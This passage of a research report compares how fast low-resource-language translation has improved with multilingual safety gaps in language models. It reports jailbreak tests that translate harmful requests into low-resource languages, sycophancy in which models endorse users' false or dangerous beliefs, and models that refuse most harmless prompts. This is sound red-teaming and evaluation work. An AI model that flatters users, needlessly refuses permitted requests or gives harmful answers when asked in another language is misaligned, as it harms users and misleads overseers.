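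Comparing one good model with another avoids this error, but the result depends on which models the test includes. M-GATE has no Google or Anthropic model from before May 2025, so the starting model, GPT-4o, may not have been the best low-resource translator of its time. A stronger starting model would make the half-life longer.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a third data point, with a gap of 0.22. This implies that the gap had a half-life of 1.2 years before GPT-5's release and 1.4 years from then to GPT-5.5 with high reasoning. The rate was nearly constant, but part of the gain came from adding reasoning, which GPT-4o lacked. Reasoning improved translation in all 27 of Burkert and colleagues' comparisons. It raised GPT-5.5's score by 0.11 in low-resource languages and 0.03 in high-resource ones.

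Other developers' results do not show the same pace. Google's gap narrowed from 0.23 with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 to 0.20 with Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, which implies a half-life of about four and a half years. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, also from 2026, averages 0.85 in high-resource languages, slightly better than GPT-4o, but only 0.26 in low-resource ones, worse than GPT-4o two years earlier.

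Any forecast depends heavily on the choice of half-life. With a half-life of four years, the trend gap, which describes the typical model on the market, would fall from 0.34 to 0.1 in about 2033. With a half-life of a year and a quarter, the gap for someone who always has the best model, with reasoning switched on, would reach 0.1 in early 2027.

### Which languages improved

The averages also conceal very different histories. These are the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 in M-GATE's ten low-resource languages:

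| Language | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Quechua | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Dzongkha | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Guarani | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Fijian | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Assamese | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Kyrgyz | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Tagalog | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Maltese | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

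Tigrinya, Quechua and Dzongkha, which GPT-4o could barely translate, account for more than half of the rise in the average with high reasoning. Leaving them out lengthens the half-life from 1.3 to 1.8 years with reasoning, and from 2.0 to 3.6 years without it. As in Google's thousand-language project, the steepest gains came in languages that started close to zero. Improving from poor to good translation took longer, and Tagalog gained only 0.05 in two years without reasoning.

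Progress was also uneven over time. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.38 in low-resource languages in late 2025, no better than GPT-4o. Its successor, GPT-5.2, averaged 0.54. Between those two models, Tigrinya rose from 0.12 to 0.56 and Dzongkha from 0.12 to 0.51, while Kyrgyz stayed at 0.56. Fitting a smooth half-life to these scores averages over a long period without improvement and a sudden jump.

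Some of the remaining gap may never close on this test. With high reasoning, GPT-5.5 scores 0.92 in Icelandic but 0.78 in Finnish and 0.77 in Indonesian, though both have far more web text than Icelandic. Burkert and colleagues note that a round-trip test can't separate a model's ability from the difficulty of preserving meaning in translation to a particular language and back.

Pronouns probably cause some of that difficulty. Finnish and Indonesian use one word for both "he" and "she", and many of M-GATE's hardest sentences depend on who did what. Six of the ten low-resource languages also use one word for both: Kyrgyz, Tagalog, Kinyarwanda, Quechua, Guarani and Fijian. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning averages 0.69 in those six and 0.81 in the other four. Ten languages are too few to prove this explanation. If it is right, part of the last 0.16 comes from grammar and the choice of sentences,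 and more training text would not remove it.

### How much weight M-GATE can bear

M-GATE compares models from different dates, and the mix of developers changes over time. If the 2024 models had come from companies that placed more or less emphasis on low-resource languages, the slope would be different even if no company had changed its methods.

The scoring introduces smaller errors in both directions. Burkert and colleagues chose the 50 hardest sentences based on where four recent models did worst, which lowers recent models' scores and probably understates their progress. The automated judges were stricter than human annotators with high-resource languages, by 0.29 points out of 5 in the validation sample, but not with low-resource ones. If that difference applied to all the scores, the gap would be about 0.07 wider at both the start and the end of the trend, and the trend's half-life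 would be 4.7 years instead of 4.0.

All three authors work at RWS TrainAI, part of a language-services company that sells data and linguistic expertise to AI developers. The company benefits if the gap in low-resource languages persists. It also keeps the test sentences private so that models can't train on them, which means outsiders can't rerun the test. But it publishes a score for every model and language, so the trend is easy to recalculate, and much of the reported result is that the gap is narrowing, which runs against the company's commercial interest.

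### What the WMT contests add

Unlike M-GATE, the annual WMT contest has professional annotators read the translations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 60 systems on 30 language pairs, with human judgements for half of the pairs. In the 2026 contest, annotators marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems and classed about half of the errors as major, according to *In the Blind* (2026), a reanalysis of the data.

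We can't estimate a second half-life from these contests, because the organisers make the test harder as the systems improve. Kocmi and colleagues subtitled the 2025 findings "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets", and they chose difficult passages and whole documents to make the test harder. Low-resource scores could therefore be lower in 2025 than in 2024 even if every system had improved.

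The change is evidence of progress in well-served languages. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from the company Cohere, calls WMT24++ "mostly 'solved'" by the best systems and much easier than the 2026 test. Marmonier and colleagues used WMT24++, which covers 54 languages, so the strongest models in their comparison may already score close to the maximum.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to rank the 2026 contest's entries without reference translations. GPT-5.5 and other large general models ranked near the top, and small open models ranked near the bottom. Human translations written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, while human-edited machine translations averaged 1.3. An automated judge may prefer text that stays close to the wording of the source, as edited machine output does, so the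 ranking is weak evidence that models beat professionals, but better evidence that small models remain well behind large ones.

### Medical leaflets and the languages of Ghana

On some practical tasks the gap is already hard to detect. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had four leading models translate 22 patient documents into eight languages and back into English. They measured how close the result was to the original with LaBSE, which represents a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. High-resource and low-resource languages scored within 0.004 of each other on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.066).

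Anyaegbuna and colleagues did find a gap in a second check, which compared the output with professional translations. The COMET score was 0.879 for high-resource languages and 0.837 for low-resource ones, a clearly significant difference. They tested only two low-resource languages, Tagalog and Haitian Creole, and they point out that failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none.

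The first result is compatible with M-GATE, where the same kind of model loses a good deal of meaning in Tagalog. Patient leaflets state things plainly and in full, while M-GATE's sentences depend on irony, allusion and unclear pronouns. A model can preserve a plain instruction like "take one tablet twice a day" long before it can preserve implied meaning. Earlier work that Anyaegbuna and colleagues cite found that in 2024 ChatGPT made more clinically significant errors in Haitian Creole discharge instructions than in Spanish or Portuguese ones, so even plain text had a visible gap until recently.

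Translation is much worse in languages that rarely appear in any test. *Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on Bible verses in 43 languages of Ghana. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 24.6 on BLEU and 29.2 on a version of chrF that also counts words, below the rough thresholds of 30 and 45 for a usable translation. No model combined high scores with consistent results across languages.

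Averaged over all the models and both metrics, the languages' scores ranged from 11.7 for Nkonya to 25.7 for Siwu. The Bible is an unusual text, and many models have probably seen parts of it in training, so the scores are weak evidence of how well these models would translate a news report or a conversation. Most of the models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

But the age of the models doesn't explain the contrast with M-GATE, because the same Gemini 2.5 Flash averages 0.59 in M-GATE's low-resource languages, well above the trend. M-GATE includes only languages with a settled spelling, a widely accepted standard form and an institution that codifies the grammar. Kurdish failed these criteria because it has two competing standards and two writing systems. All ten of M-GATE's low-resource languages have national or provincial status.

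M-GATE's half-lives therefore come from languages with more institutional support than most. The Ghanaian languages have no comparable figure. Moore and colleagues found that 42 of the 43 had never appeared in a major multilingual translation test, so they have no earlier scores to measure progress from.

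## Was the catch-up due to scale, data or transfer?

Low-resource translation improved because developers trained larger models on more text, because they gathered or commissioned translations in particular languages, and because training in one language improved results in others. Scaling can affect anything a model does, but translated Yoruba sentences mainly improve translation, and teaching a model to refuse harmful requests in Yoruba may take different data. If most of the catch-up came from work on particular languages, safety gaps may not close at the same pace unless someone does the equivalent work for safety.

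### What size does for a small language

Researchers fit scaling laws to many training runs to predict how a model's loss falls as the model grows. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a test text, so lower is better. Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained more than 200 translation models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Most of the models covered two languages besides English, such as German and Chinese, in varying proportions. Every language pair had at least 600 million sentences, which left model size as the main constraint. The loss in each language followed

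*L* = *β* × *N*^(−*α*) + *L*∞

where *N* is the number of parameters, *L*∞ is a floor that no model can get below however large it is, *α* sets how fast the loss falls towards that floor, and *β* sets how far above it the curve starts. Changing a language's share of the training changed *β* and left the other two constants alone.

Suppose that loss on German is 0.4 above its floor in a model trained on little German, and 0.2 above it in an equally large model trained on a lot. Under this law, a size increase that halves the first excess also halves the second, leaving 0.2 and 0.1. The difference shrinks, but the ratio stays at 2. Scaling therefore reduces the absolute disadvantage of having a small share of the training data but never eliminates it.

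Fernandes and colleagues also calculated how large a German-only model would have to be to match a shared one. When German made up 5% of the training, the shared model translated into German as well as a German-only model with more than 15% of its parameters, and into English as well as one with more than 30%. These percentages did not depend on the size of the shared model. A language with a small share of the training therefore gets several times more out of a shared model than that share would suggest.

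### What size cannot do without text

Low-resource languages don't have 600 million sentences. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied what happens when text runs short, using 774 training runs of general language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The laws they fitted to single languages have the form

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*α*

where *E* is the floor, the second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. *D* is the amount of text in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

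The collection they used has 2.8 trillion tokens of English and 770 million of Swahili, or 0.03% as much. Putting these amounts into the published fits gives the following losses above the floor:

| | Due to size, 1 billion parameters | Due to size, 8 billion parameters | Due to limited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Swahili | 0.28 | 0.17 | 1.21 |

A 1-billion-parameter model's small size adds more to its loss in English than lack of text does, but in Swahili lack of text adds four times as much as small size. Making the model eight times larger would lower the Swahili loss by 0.12, while training it on eight times as much Swahili text would lower it by about 0.5.

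The exact figures are not very reliable. The fit puts the floor for Swahili at zero, which would mean that a perfect model could predict every word, so some of the 1.21 in the data term probably belongs to the floor. If the true floor were close to the English one of 0.67, the data term would be about 0.54, which is still nearly double the model-size term.

A developer can train on the same text several times, but each pass adds less. In the full version of the law, a language with *U* unique tokens that a model trains on for *D* tokens in total, where *D* is larger than *U*, counts as having

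*U* × [1 + (1 − e^(−*λ*(*D*/*U* − 1))) / *λ*]

tokens. The constant *λ* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. With a *λ* of 0.5, for example, no amount of repetition could make the text worth more than three times its length. Longpre and colleagues saw this limit in Hindi and Swahili, where extra computation brought diminishing returns after many passes over the same text.

The full law also adds text in other languages to *D*, weighted by how much it helps. For models trained on several languages, a version that counted only a language's own text failed completely to predict the loss of the largest models. Adding the other languages' text let the law explain 89% of the variation in that loss. So a low-resource language that has no more text of its own to add can still gain from scaling, but only through text in other languages.

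### The curse of multilinguality

Other languages also take up room, as French and German did in Google's early shared models. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues measured it by training models on between 4 and 50 languages in equal shares, and fitted the law

*L* = *L*∞ + *A* × *K*^*φ*/*N*^*α* + *B* × *K*^*ψ*/*D*^*γ*

where *K* is the number of languages, *D* is now the text per language, and *α* and *γ* are separate exponents. They found that *φ* = 0.11 and *ψ* = −0.04. Because *φ* is positive, adding languages raises the loss due to limited size. Because *ψ* is negative, adding languages lowers the loss due to limited data, which is the effect of transfer.

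For example, to cover four times as many languages without any of them getting worse, a developer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the text. Without transfer, the text would have to quadruple, so transfer reduces the text needed per language by 32%. Computation increases about 3.8 times, slightly less than the fourfold increase in languages.

*Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (2022) reached a compatible result with translation models. It compared a model trained on 15.2 million English–Spanish examples with a model a quarter of the size trained on 3.8 million. Training on other languages began to do more harm than good at the same point in both, which suggests that the effect depends on a model's size relative to its data. In translation into English, interference appeared only in the smallest model.

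Larger models ease the curse of multilinguality, in which languages compete for a model's capacity, but this explains less of the catch-up than one might expect. In Google's 2019 comparison, sharing a model hurt mainly the languages with the most data, so the added capacity mostly restores their quality. Larger models also made broad coverage practical, since a developer could add small languages without making French translation worse.

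### Where the translated text came from

Some of the apparent effect of scale comes from translation data that nobody set out to collect. PaLM, a Google language model, learned to translate without a dedicated translation stage. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) examined its 780 billion tokens of training text and found that 1.4% of the natural-language examples contained more than one language. These examples included over 30 million translated pairs linking English to 44 other languages. A translation system trained on the pairs performed about as well as one trained on the same amount of data from the WMT contests. Larger web collections bring in more such pairs, but 44 languages is a small fraction of the number later systems covered.

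Meta's *Omnilingual MT* has the broadest evidence on how much translated text a language needs. The team plotted the quality of Bible translations in 1,560 languages against the number of parallel documents, most of them single sentences with a translation. Quality was clearly higher above about one million documents, and it also changed near 40,000, roughly the size of a Bible plus one more source. The plot can't show that the documents caused the higher quality, because languages with a million translated sentences also tend to have more monolingual text and more speakers online. Some languages above the threshold still did badly, which the team attributes to poor or narrow data, rare scripts and mislabelled languages.

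Developers who lack translated text can mine it, generate it or pay for it. To mine it, they convert sentences from separate collections into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then pair the sentences whose numbers are closest. This worked on a large scale for *No Language Left Behind*, but in Meta's newer project it produced only about 100,000 pairs in 60 languages. Adding those pairs to the training data of a 3-billion-parameter model raised its average chrF++ score for translation into English from 42.09 to 42.16.

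Back-translation did more. In a test on a model of the same size, synthetic pairs raised the score for translation from English into low-resource languages from 17.0 to 20.8, and into high-resource languages from 44.7 to 46.3, which narrowed the gap by about 2 points. For the languages with the least data, the score for translation into English peaked at 41.1 when synthetic text made up a fifth of the training mix, and fell to 39.9 when it made up three-quarters. The other groups kept improving as the share rose.

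The most direct method is to commission translations. For a collection called MeDLEy, linguists wrote 605 short paragraphs designed to cover 61 grammatical functions, such as showing respect or saying where something is. Professional translators put them into 109 low-resource languages, working from whichever of several widely spoken languages suited them. This produced only about 2,200 sentences per language. The team used the sentences to further train Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion parameters, in five African languages, including Wolof and Yoruba. Its average score for translating from English rose from 8.5 to 22.3 on a new test set called BOUQuET. Two similar collections raised it to 28.1, still well below the rough threshold of 45 for a usable translation.

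The same 2,200 sentences helped *No Language Left Behind* much less, since it already covered all five languages. Its score rose from 39.4 to 43.4 when translating into English and fell slightly when translating from English. A little data helps most when a model has almost none, which may be why the steepest gains in the translation record came in languages that started close to zero.

An even more extreme case is Dhao, an Indonesian language with fewer than 5,000 speakers. Setiawan, Merx and Lau (2026), in *Context Volume Drives Performance*, had a New Testament, a partial Old Testament and a grammar book to work with. They tested translation from English on 500 verses of Genesis, using the word-piece version of BLEU:

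| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 3.0 |
| Gemini with five fixed example sentences | 7.4 |
| Small translation model trained on the New Testament | 7.7 |
| Gemini correcting that model's draft, without examples | 10.7 |
| The same, with about 137 relevant examples and a 2,375-entry word list | 19.9 |

Gemini's general training had given it almost no ability to write Dhao. But the small model trained on Dhao also did badly on Genesis, whose vocabulary differs from that of the New Testament. The best result needed both the Dhao data and a general model that could use more than a hundred examples and a word list at once. Scale and data each made the other more useful here, so it makes little sense to credit either with a fixed share of the gain. The data came from missionaries and a linguist who had worked on the language for their own reasons.

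### Help from related languages

In the Bible test, some languages with fewer than 1,000 parallel documents translated as well as languages with far more. After inspecting them, the Omnilingual team suggested that they benefited from transfer from very similar high-resource languages. This is a hypothesis, since the team didn't retrain the model without the related languages. It fits Google's earlier finding that Quechua, K'iche' and other languages with few relatives in the model gained least from adding hundreds of languages.

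Learning one language helps a model translate a close relative because the two share words, grammar and often spelling. A model that can already translate Spanish has much of what it needs for a smaller Romance language, and a few sentences may be enough to teach it the differences. For an isolated language, the model has to learn nearly all the vocabulary from text in that language.

Longpre and colleagues tried to measure how much one language helps a model learn another. For example, they trained one model on Portuguese alone and another on equal amounts of Spanish and Portuguese. If the mixed model needs twice as many tokens to reach the same loss in Portuguese, it has used as much Portuguese as the first model, so Spanish scores 0. If it needs only one and a half times as many, Spanish scores 0.5. A negative score means that the second language made the first harder to learn.

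English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so a shared script helped mostly by reducing interference. Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language. In larger models, the negative scores moved closer to zero and the positive ones rose slightly. But Longpre and colleagues measured only about 80 pairs directly, all among ten fairly well-served languages, and estimated the rest, including those with Urdu and Pashto, from other training runs.

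Fernandes and colleagues found no such benefit from similarity. Pairing German with French in training worked no better than pairing it with Chinese. This is probably because each language had hundreds of millions of sentences, which left the model little to learn about German from French. Transfer matters most when a language has little text of its own, so experiments on high-resource languages will tend to miss it.

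Longpre and colleagues also compared training a single-language model from scratch with continuing to train a model that already covered some 400 languages, which gives a better idea of how much transfer helps small languages. Training from scratch gave better results only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A developer with 770 million tokens of Swahili would have to repeat them nearly 190 times to reach 144 billion. For a language with that little data, starting from a multilingual model is almost always better.

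Scripts may matter so much because related languages in one script share word pieces. In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested 15 models on 22 language pairs and measured what share of each model's vocabulary appeared in a sample of each language. One version of the Qwen model has 151,669 pieces, and 3,000 Arabic sentences used 2,469 of them, or 1.6%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had some of the lowest shares, and translation scores dropped in the pairs that included them. The correlation between vocabulary use and the COMET score was between 0.47 and 0.72 in all but one of the model versions. Scores were also lower for pairs of languages with very different structures.

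Qian and Scherrer stress that these are correlations. Low vocabulary use may only reflect how little training text a model had in the language. Also, only a few of the languages they studied are low-resource. But if vocabulary is a cause, adding parameters won't fix it, because developers choose the vocabulary before training. The Omnilingual team expanded its vocabulary to 256,000 pieces and changed how the software splits text in poorly served scripts.

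Extra computation when answering doesn't reliably help either. The reasoning models that Qian and Scherrer tested wrote longer chains of reasoning when translating into languages with low vocabulary use. Longer reasoning was associated with larger improvements over the version without reasoning in the Qwen models, but with worse results in DeepSeek's V3.2. Reasoning always helped in M-GATE, so the benefit may depend on the model, or on stray explanations in the output that lower automatic scores.

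### How much came without work aimed at the language

Meta's results allow a rough comparison between scaling and targeted work. Llama 3 comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and its developers had optimised it for only eight high-resource languages. The Omnilingual team took an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, enlarged its vocabulary, and trained it further on plain, translated and synthetic text in well over a thousand languages. All three models took the BOUQuET test, with these chrF++ scores:

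| | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From English** | | | |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 52.7 | 13.1 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 60.2 | 23.7 | 36.5 |
| Omnilingual, 8 billion | 60.7 | 30.8 | 29.9 |
| **Into English** | | | |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 61.0 | 27.5 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 65.0 | 33.3 | 31.7 |
| Omnilingual, 8 billion | 65.1 | 38.7 | 26.4 |

Scaling alone raised low-resource scores by 10.6 points for translation from English and 5.8 points for translation into English, more than half the gain from targeted training. But it also raised high-resource scores, so the gap narrowed by only 3.1 and 1.8 points, between a quarter and a third of the 9.7 and 7.1 points by which targeted training narrowed it.

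This comparison probably understates the effect of scaling, because it adds parameters but not text. A newer general model is also trained on a larger web collection, with more small languages and more accidental translations. The comparison may also understate the effect of targeted work, because the Omnilingual model is small and, as the Dhao case suggests, the same data might improve translation more in a larger model.

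Scaling did better where there was no data to add. For languages with fewer than 1,000 parallel documents, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 14.3 when translating from English and the Omnilingual model scored 12.6, though both scores are far from usable.

Targeted work on data and training also had less effect at the top of the quality range. The Omnilingual team used automatic scores to predict human ratings on a five-point scale. It estimated that its Llama-based model translated 440 languages into English passably (at least 2.5), compared with 221 for *No Language Left Behind*, but that each model translated only about 130 well (at least 3.5). These estimates come from Bible verses, which the models may have seen in training.

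The earlier record supports the same conclusion. The gains from 2019 to 2022 relied on extra exposure to small languages, back-translation, mining and newly collected text, and Maltese probably scores high because of institutional support. In all these cases people had worked on low-resource languages, sometimes on several at once, and larger shared models then increased the benefit of that work.

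The causes are hardest to separate in the commercial models since 2023, which supply the half-lives of one to five years, because their developers rarely publish the training data, the model sizes or the languages they worked on. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, scores jumped for Tigrinya and Dzongkha, which use scripts that few other languages share, but stayed flat for Kyrgyz, which uses Cyrillic. New text or better vocabulary for those rarer scripts would explain this pattern more easily than a general increase in scale, but only OpenAI could confirm it. M-GATE's strong correlation between quality and web share, however, is what one would expect if most developers simply trained on whatever the web contained.

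Scaling and transfer probably produced a substantial part of the improvement in low-resource translation, but less than half of the narrowing of the gap. With scaling alone, the gap's half-life would then be at least twice as long as the measured one, or about eight years instead of four for the average model in M-GATE. That estimate depends heavily on one family of models from 2024, and it assumes the contributions are additive.

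## How large are the safety gaps, and do newer and larger models have smaller ones?

Researchers have measured safety gaps directly since 2023, though usually with a new test each time. The leading models of 2023 had gaps of roughly 10 to 15 percentage points in low-resource languages on ordinary harmful requests. Later tests have found gaps ranging from none detectable to 20 points. Newer models mostly give fewer unsafe answers in every language, but it is much less clear that their gaps are smaller. On one test the gap narrowed between ChatGPT and GPT-4, while on another it widened over three generations of a Chinese model family.

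### The first measurements, in 2023

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, built a test called MultiJail from 315 harmful requests in English. Native speakers translated them into nine languages, three from each of three resource levels. The low-resource languages, each with less than 0.1% of web text, were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Deng and colleagues put every version to ChatGPT and GPT-4, translated the answers into English by machine and had GPT-4 judge them. These are the unsafe-response rates:

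| | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

The safety gap in low-resource languages was 14.3 points for ChatGPT and 9.2 for GPT-4. These differences are more reliable than the ratios, because ChatGPT gave only two unsafe answers in English and GPT-4 only three. One more from ChatGPT would have cut its ratio from 24 to 16.

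GPT-4's advantage over ChatGPT was greatest in the medium-resource languages (Arabic, Korean and Thai), where its gap was 70% smaller. In the low-resource languages, its gap was 36% smaller. ChatGPT did worst in Bengali, where 28% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 13% of GPT-4's.

Someone who tried each request in all nine languages would have gotten unsafe answers to more requests than these averages suggest. ChatGPT gave an unsafe answer in at least one language to 45% of the requests, and GPT-4 did so for 27%.

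Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, published a second test, XSafety, in the same month. It has 2,800 prompts in each of ten widely spoken languages and covers 14 kinds of problem, from insults to privacy. Professional translators corrected a machine translation of the prompts in two rounds. Wang and colleagues tested four models:

| | English | Average of other languages | Gap | Bengali |
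|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 15.9% | 14.9 points | 37.4% |
| PaLM-2 | 10.3% | 18.7% | 8.4 points | 21.9% |
| Llama 2 | 14.6% | 23.6% | 9.0 points | not supported |
| Vicuna | 6.0% | 33.4% | 27.4 points | 81.6% |

ChatGPT was ten times as safe as Google's PaLM-2 in English, but only slightly safer on average in the other languages, and less safe in Bengali. Wang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had put more effort into safety, most of it in English. Safety work done mostly in English makes a model safer overall but widens the gap between English and other languages.

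XSafety measures more than refusals. In the category where the models had the most trouble outside English, they have to pick the dangerous option from a list, such as using a blanket or antifreeze to keep warm. A wrong answer in this category shows missing knowledge or poor comprehension, which more training text could plausibly fix.

The automated judge introduced errors too. Wang and colleagues had people regrade 4,000 answers from two of the models in eight languages. In that sample, ChatGPT's average gap was 6.2 points using the human grades and 8.4 using the automated ones. Llama 2's average gap was 15.2 points using either set of grades.

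Both teams tested the same version of ChatGPT, so we can compare the tests themselves. In Chinese, its unsafe-response rate was 2.2% on MultiJail and 8.1% on XSafety. In Bengali, the rates were 28% and 37%, respectively. Comparing a 2023 figure from one test with a 2026 figure from another could therefore show a large change even if the models had stayed the same.

### European languages in 2024

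Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, tested five leading models in the 24 official languages of the European Union. They used 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones that look harmful, all translated by machine. For each model they fitted the curve

*P*(model helps) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*β*₀ + *β*₁*X*)))

to the answers to harmful prompts, where *X* is the logarithm of a language's share of web text. A negative *β*₁ means that the model helps more often in languages with less text. Only GPT-4o (−0.15) and Mistral Large 2 (−0.19) had a slope that was statistically significant. If the logarithm is the natural one, the fitted rate rises from about 4% in English to 13% in Maltese for GPT-4o, and from 4% to 18% for Mistral.

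Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B had no significant slope. This is less impressive for Claude and Gemini because they also refused most harmless prompts. In a language with about 1% of web text, such as Czech, they helped with only about 1% of the harmful prompts, but Claude refused 71% of the harmless ones and Gemini 89%, compared with 37% for GPT-4o and 39% for Mistral. The harmless prompts were chosen to provoke mistaken refusals, so high rates are expected, but a model that refuses most suspicious-looking requests in every language will show little gap between languages.

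The study also had limited power to find one. If 1% of answers are unsafe, a hundred prompts produce about one unsafe answer per language. Only Latvian, Irish and Maltese had less than 0.1% of web text, and translation systems handle Maltese far better than its web share predicts. Machine translation, on the other hand, probably exaggerated the slopes. Kanepajs and colleagues checked 19 harmful prompts that GPT-4o had answered in Latvian and found that translation had made two of them harmless.

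### Tests with human graders and Indian languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026) reports the results of a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with partners from Japan, Kenya, France and elsewhere. The partners gave over 6,000 prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. An automated judge graded the answers, then people who knew each language checked the grades and made the final decision.

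On average, 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's were acceptable, though the report doesn't identify which model was which. Results in the other languages were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones, and Mandarin and Japanese fell short as well as Swahili. The pattern varied with the type of harm. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. In Swahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 points within a single category.

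These gaps reflect relevance as well as safety, because harmless but irrelevant answers, in Telugu for example, did not count as acceptable. Most of the results also come from a single run per language, and both models date from 2024.

Human and automated graders disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, which is as large as the difference between languages that the test was meant to measure. The most common cause was that the automated grader accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. Automated grading can therefore understate a gap, although it overstated ChatGPT's on XSafety.

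A smaller test of Indian languages found large differences between models that are hidden when their results are averaged. *Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) put 280 prompts to three open models in English and five Indian languages. The average unsafe-response rate was 4.7% in English, 6.1% in Hindi, about 10% in Marathi and Assamese, and 21 to 22% in Kannada and Gujarati. Llama 3 8B had rates above 45% in Kannada and Gujarati, which added at least 15 points to the averages for those languages, while GPT-OSS 20B was rarely unsafe in any language.

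More than half of the Kannada answers were neither refusals nor harmful. For example, one model responded to a request about phishing by discussing Karnataka's silk and sandalwood. About 56% of the English answers also fell into neither group, so the results don't support Shukla and colleagues' interpretation of such answers as a breakdown of safety specific to the Indian languages.

### A safety failure that is not about refusal

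Models can also fail through sycophancy, a tendency to endorse whatever the user believes, even if it is false or dangerous. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, across 38 languages and 33 topics.

They didn't ask the models to write anything. For each prompt *x* they prepared two fixed answers, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined, and calculated how probable the model considered each:

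*S*(*x*, *y*) = (1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(*t*ᵢ | *x*, *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *y* is the answer and *t*₁ to *t*_N are its tokens. Dividing by *N* keeps a long answer from losing merely because it is long. A model counted as sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeing answer had the higher score. The share of such prompts is the sycophancy rate:

| Model | High-resource (19 languages) | Low-resource (14) | Almost no training data (5) |
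|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The last group, which includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese, had rates 11 to 36 points higher than the high-resource languages. The difference was about the same on dangerous topics as on harmless ones. For Qwen, it was 19.8 points on topics such as illegal activities and 18.2 points on topics such as technology.

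Shah and colleagues argue that their method separates a model's preferences from its ability to write a language, but the results still depend on how well the model reads it. A model that understood no Khmer would have no reason to prefer either answer and might choose the agreeing one about half the time. Most of the rates in the last column are not far from 50%, so some of the increase may come from confusion. Confusion could also explain why the topic made little difference. But it is a weaker explanation for the worst cases, in which models preferred the agreeing answer to more than 70% of dangerous prompts in languages like Khmer and Lao.

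Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M had almost no safety gap in the 14 low-resource languages, many of them Indian. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training and vocabularies designed for those languages. Both models did much worse in languages that the training and vocabularies were not designed for. Sarvam-M, the largest of the six models, had the smallest gap in the 14 low-resource languages but the widest in the other group.

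Shah and colleagues conclude that coverage of a language matters and model size does not. Their comparison supports the first claim better than the second. They tested only one size of each model, none above 24 billion parameters, and the models came from different developers and differed in much more than size. Measuring the effect of size or age requires comparing successive models from the same developer.

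### Three generations of Qwen

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with Alibaba's Qwen models. The test has 100,440 harmful requests in ten languages, each pairing a question with a picture. In about half, the harm is in the words and the picture is harmless background, while in the rest most of the harm is in the picture.

They tested small models from three generations, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and averaged the results within each generation. Average unsafe-response rates fell from 54% to 47% to 31%, and they fell in all ten languages. On the text-based risks, however, the difference between English and Chinese on one side and the other eight languages on the other kept growing:

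| | English and Chinese | Eight other languages | Difference | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
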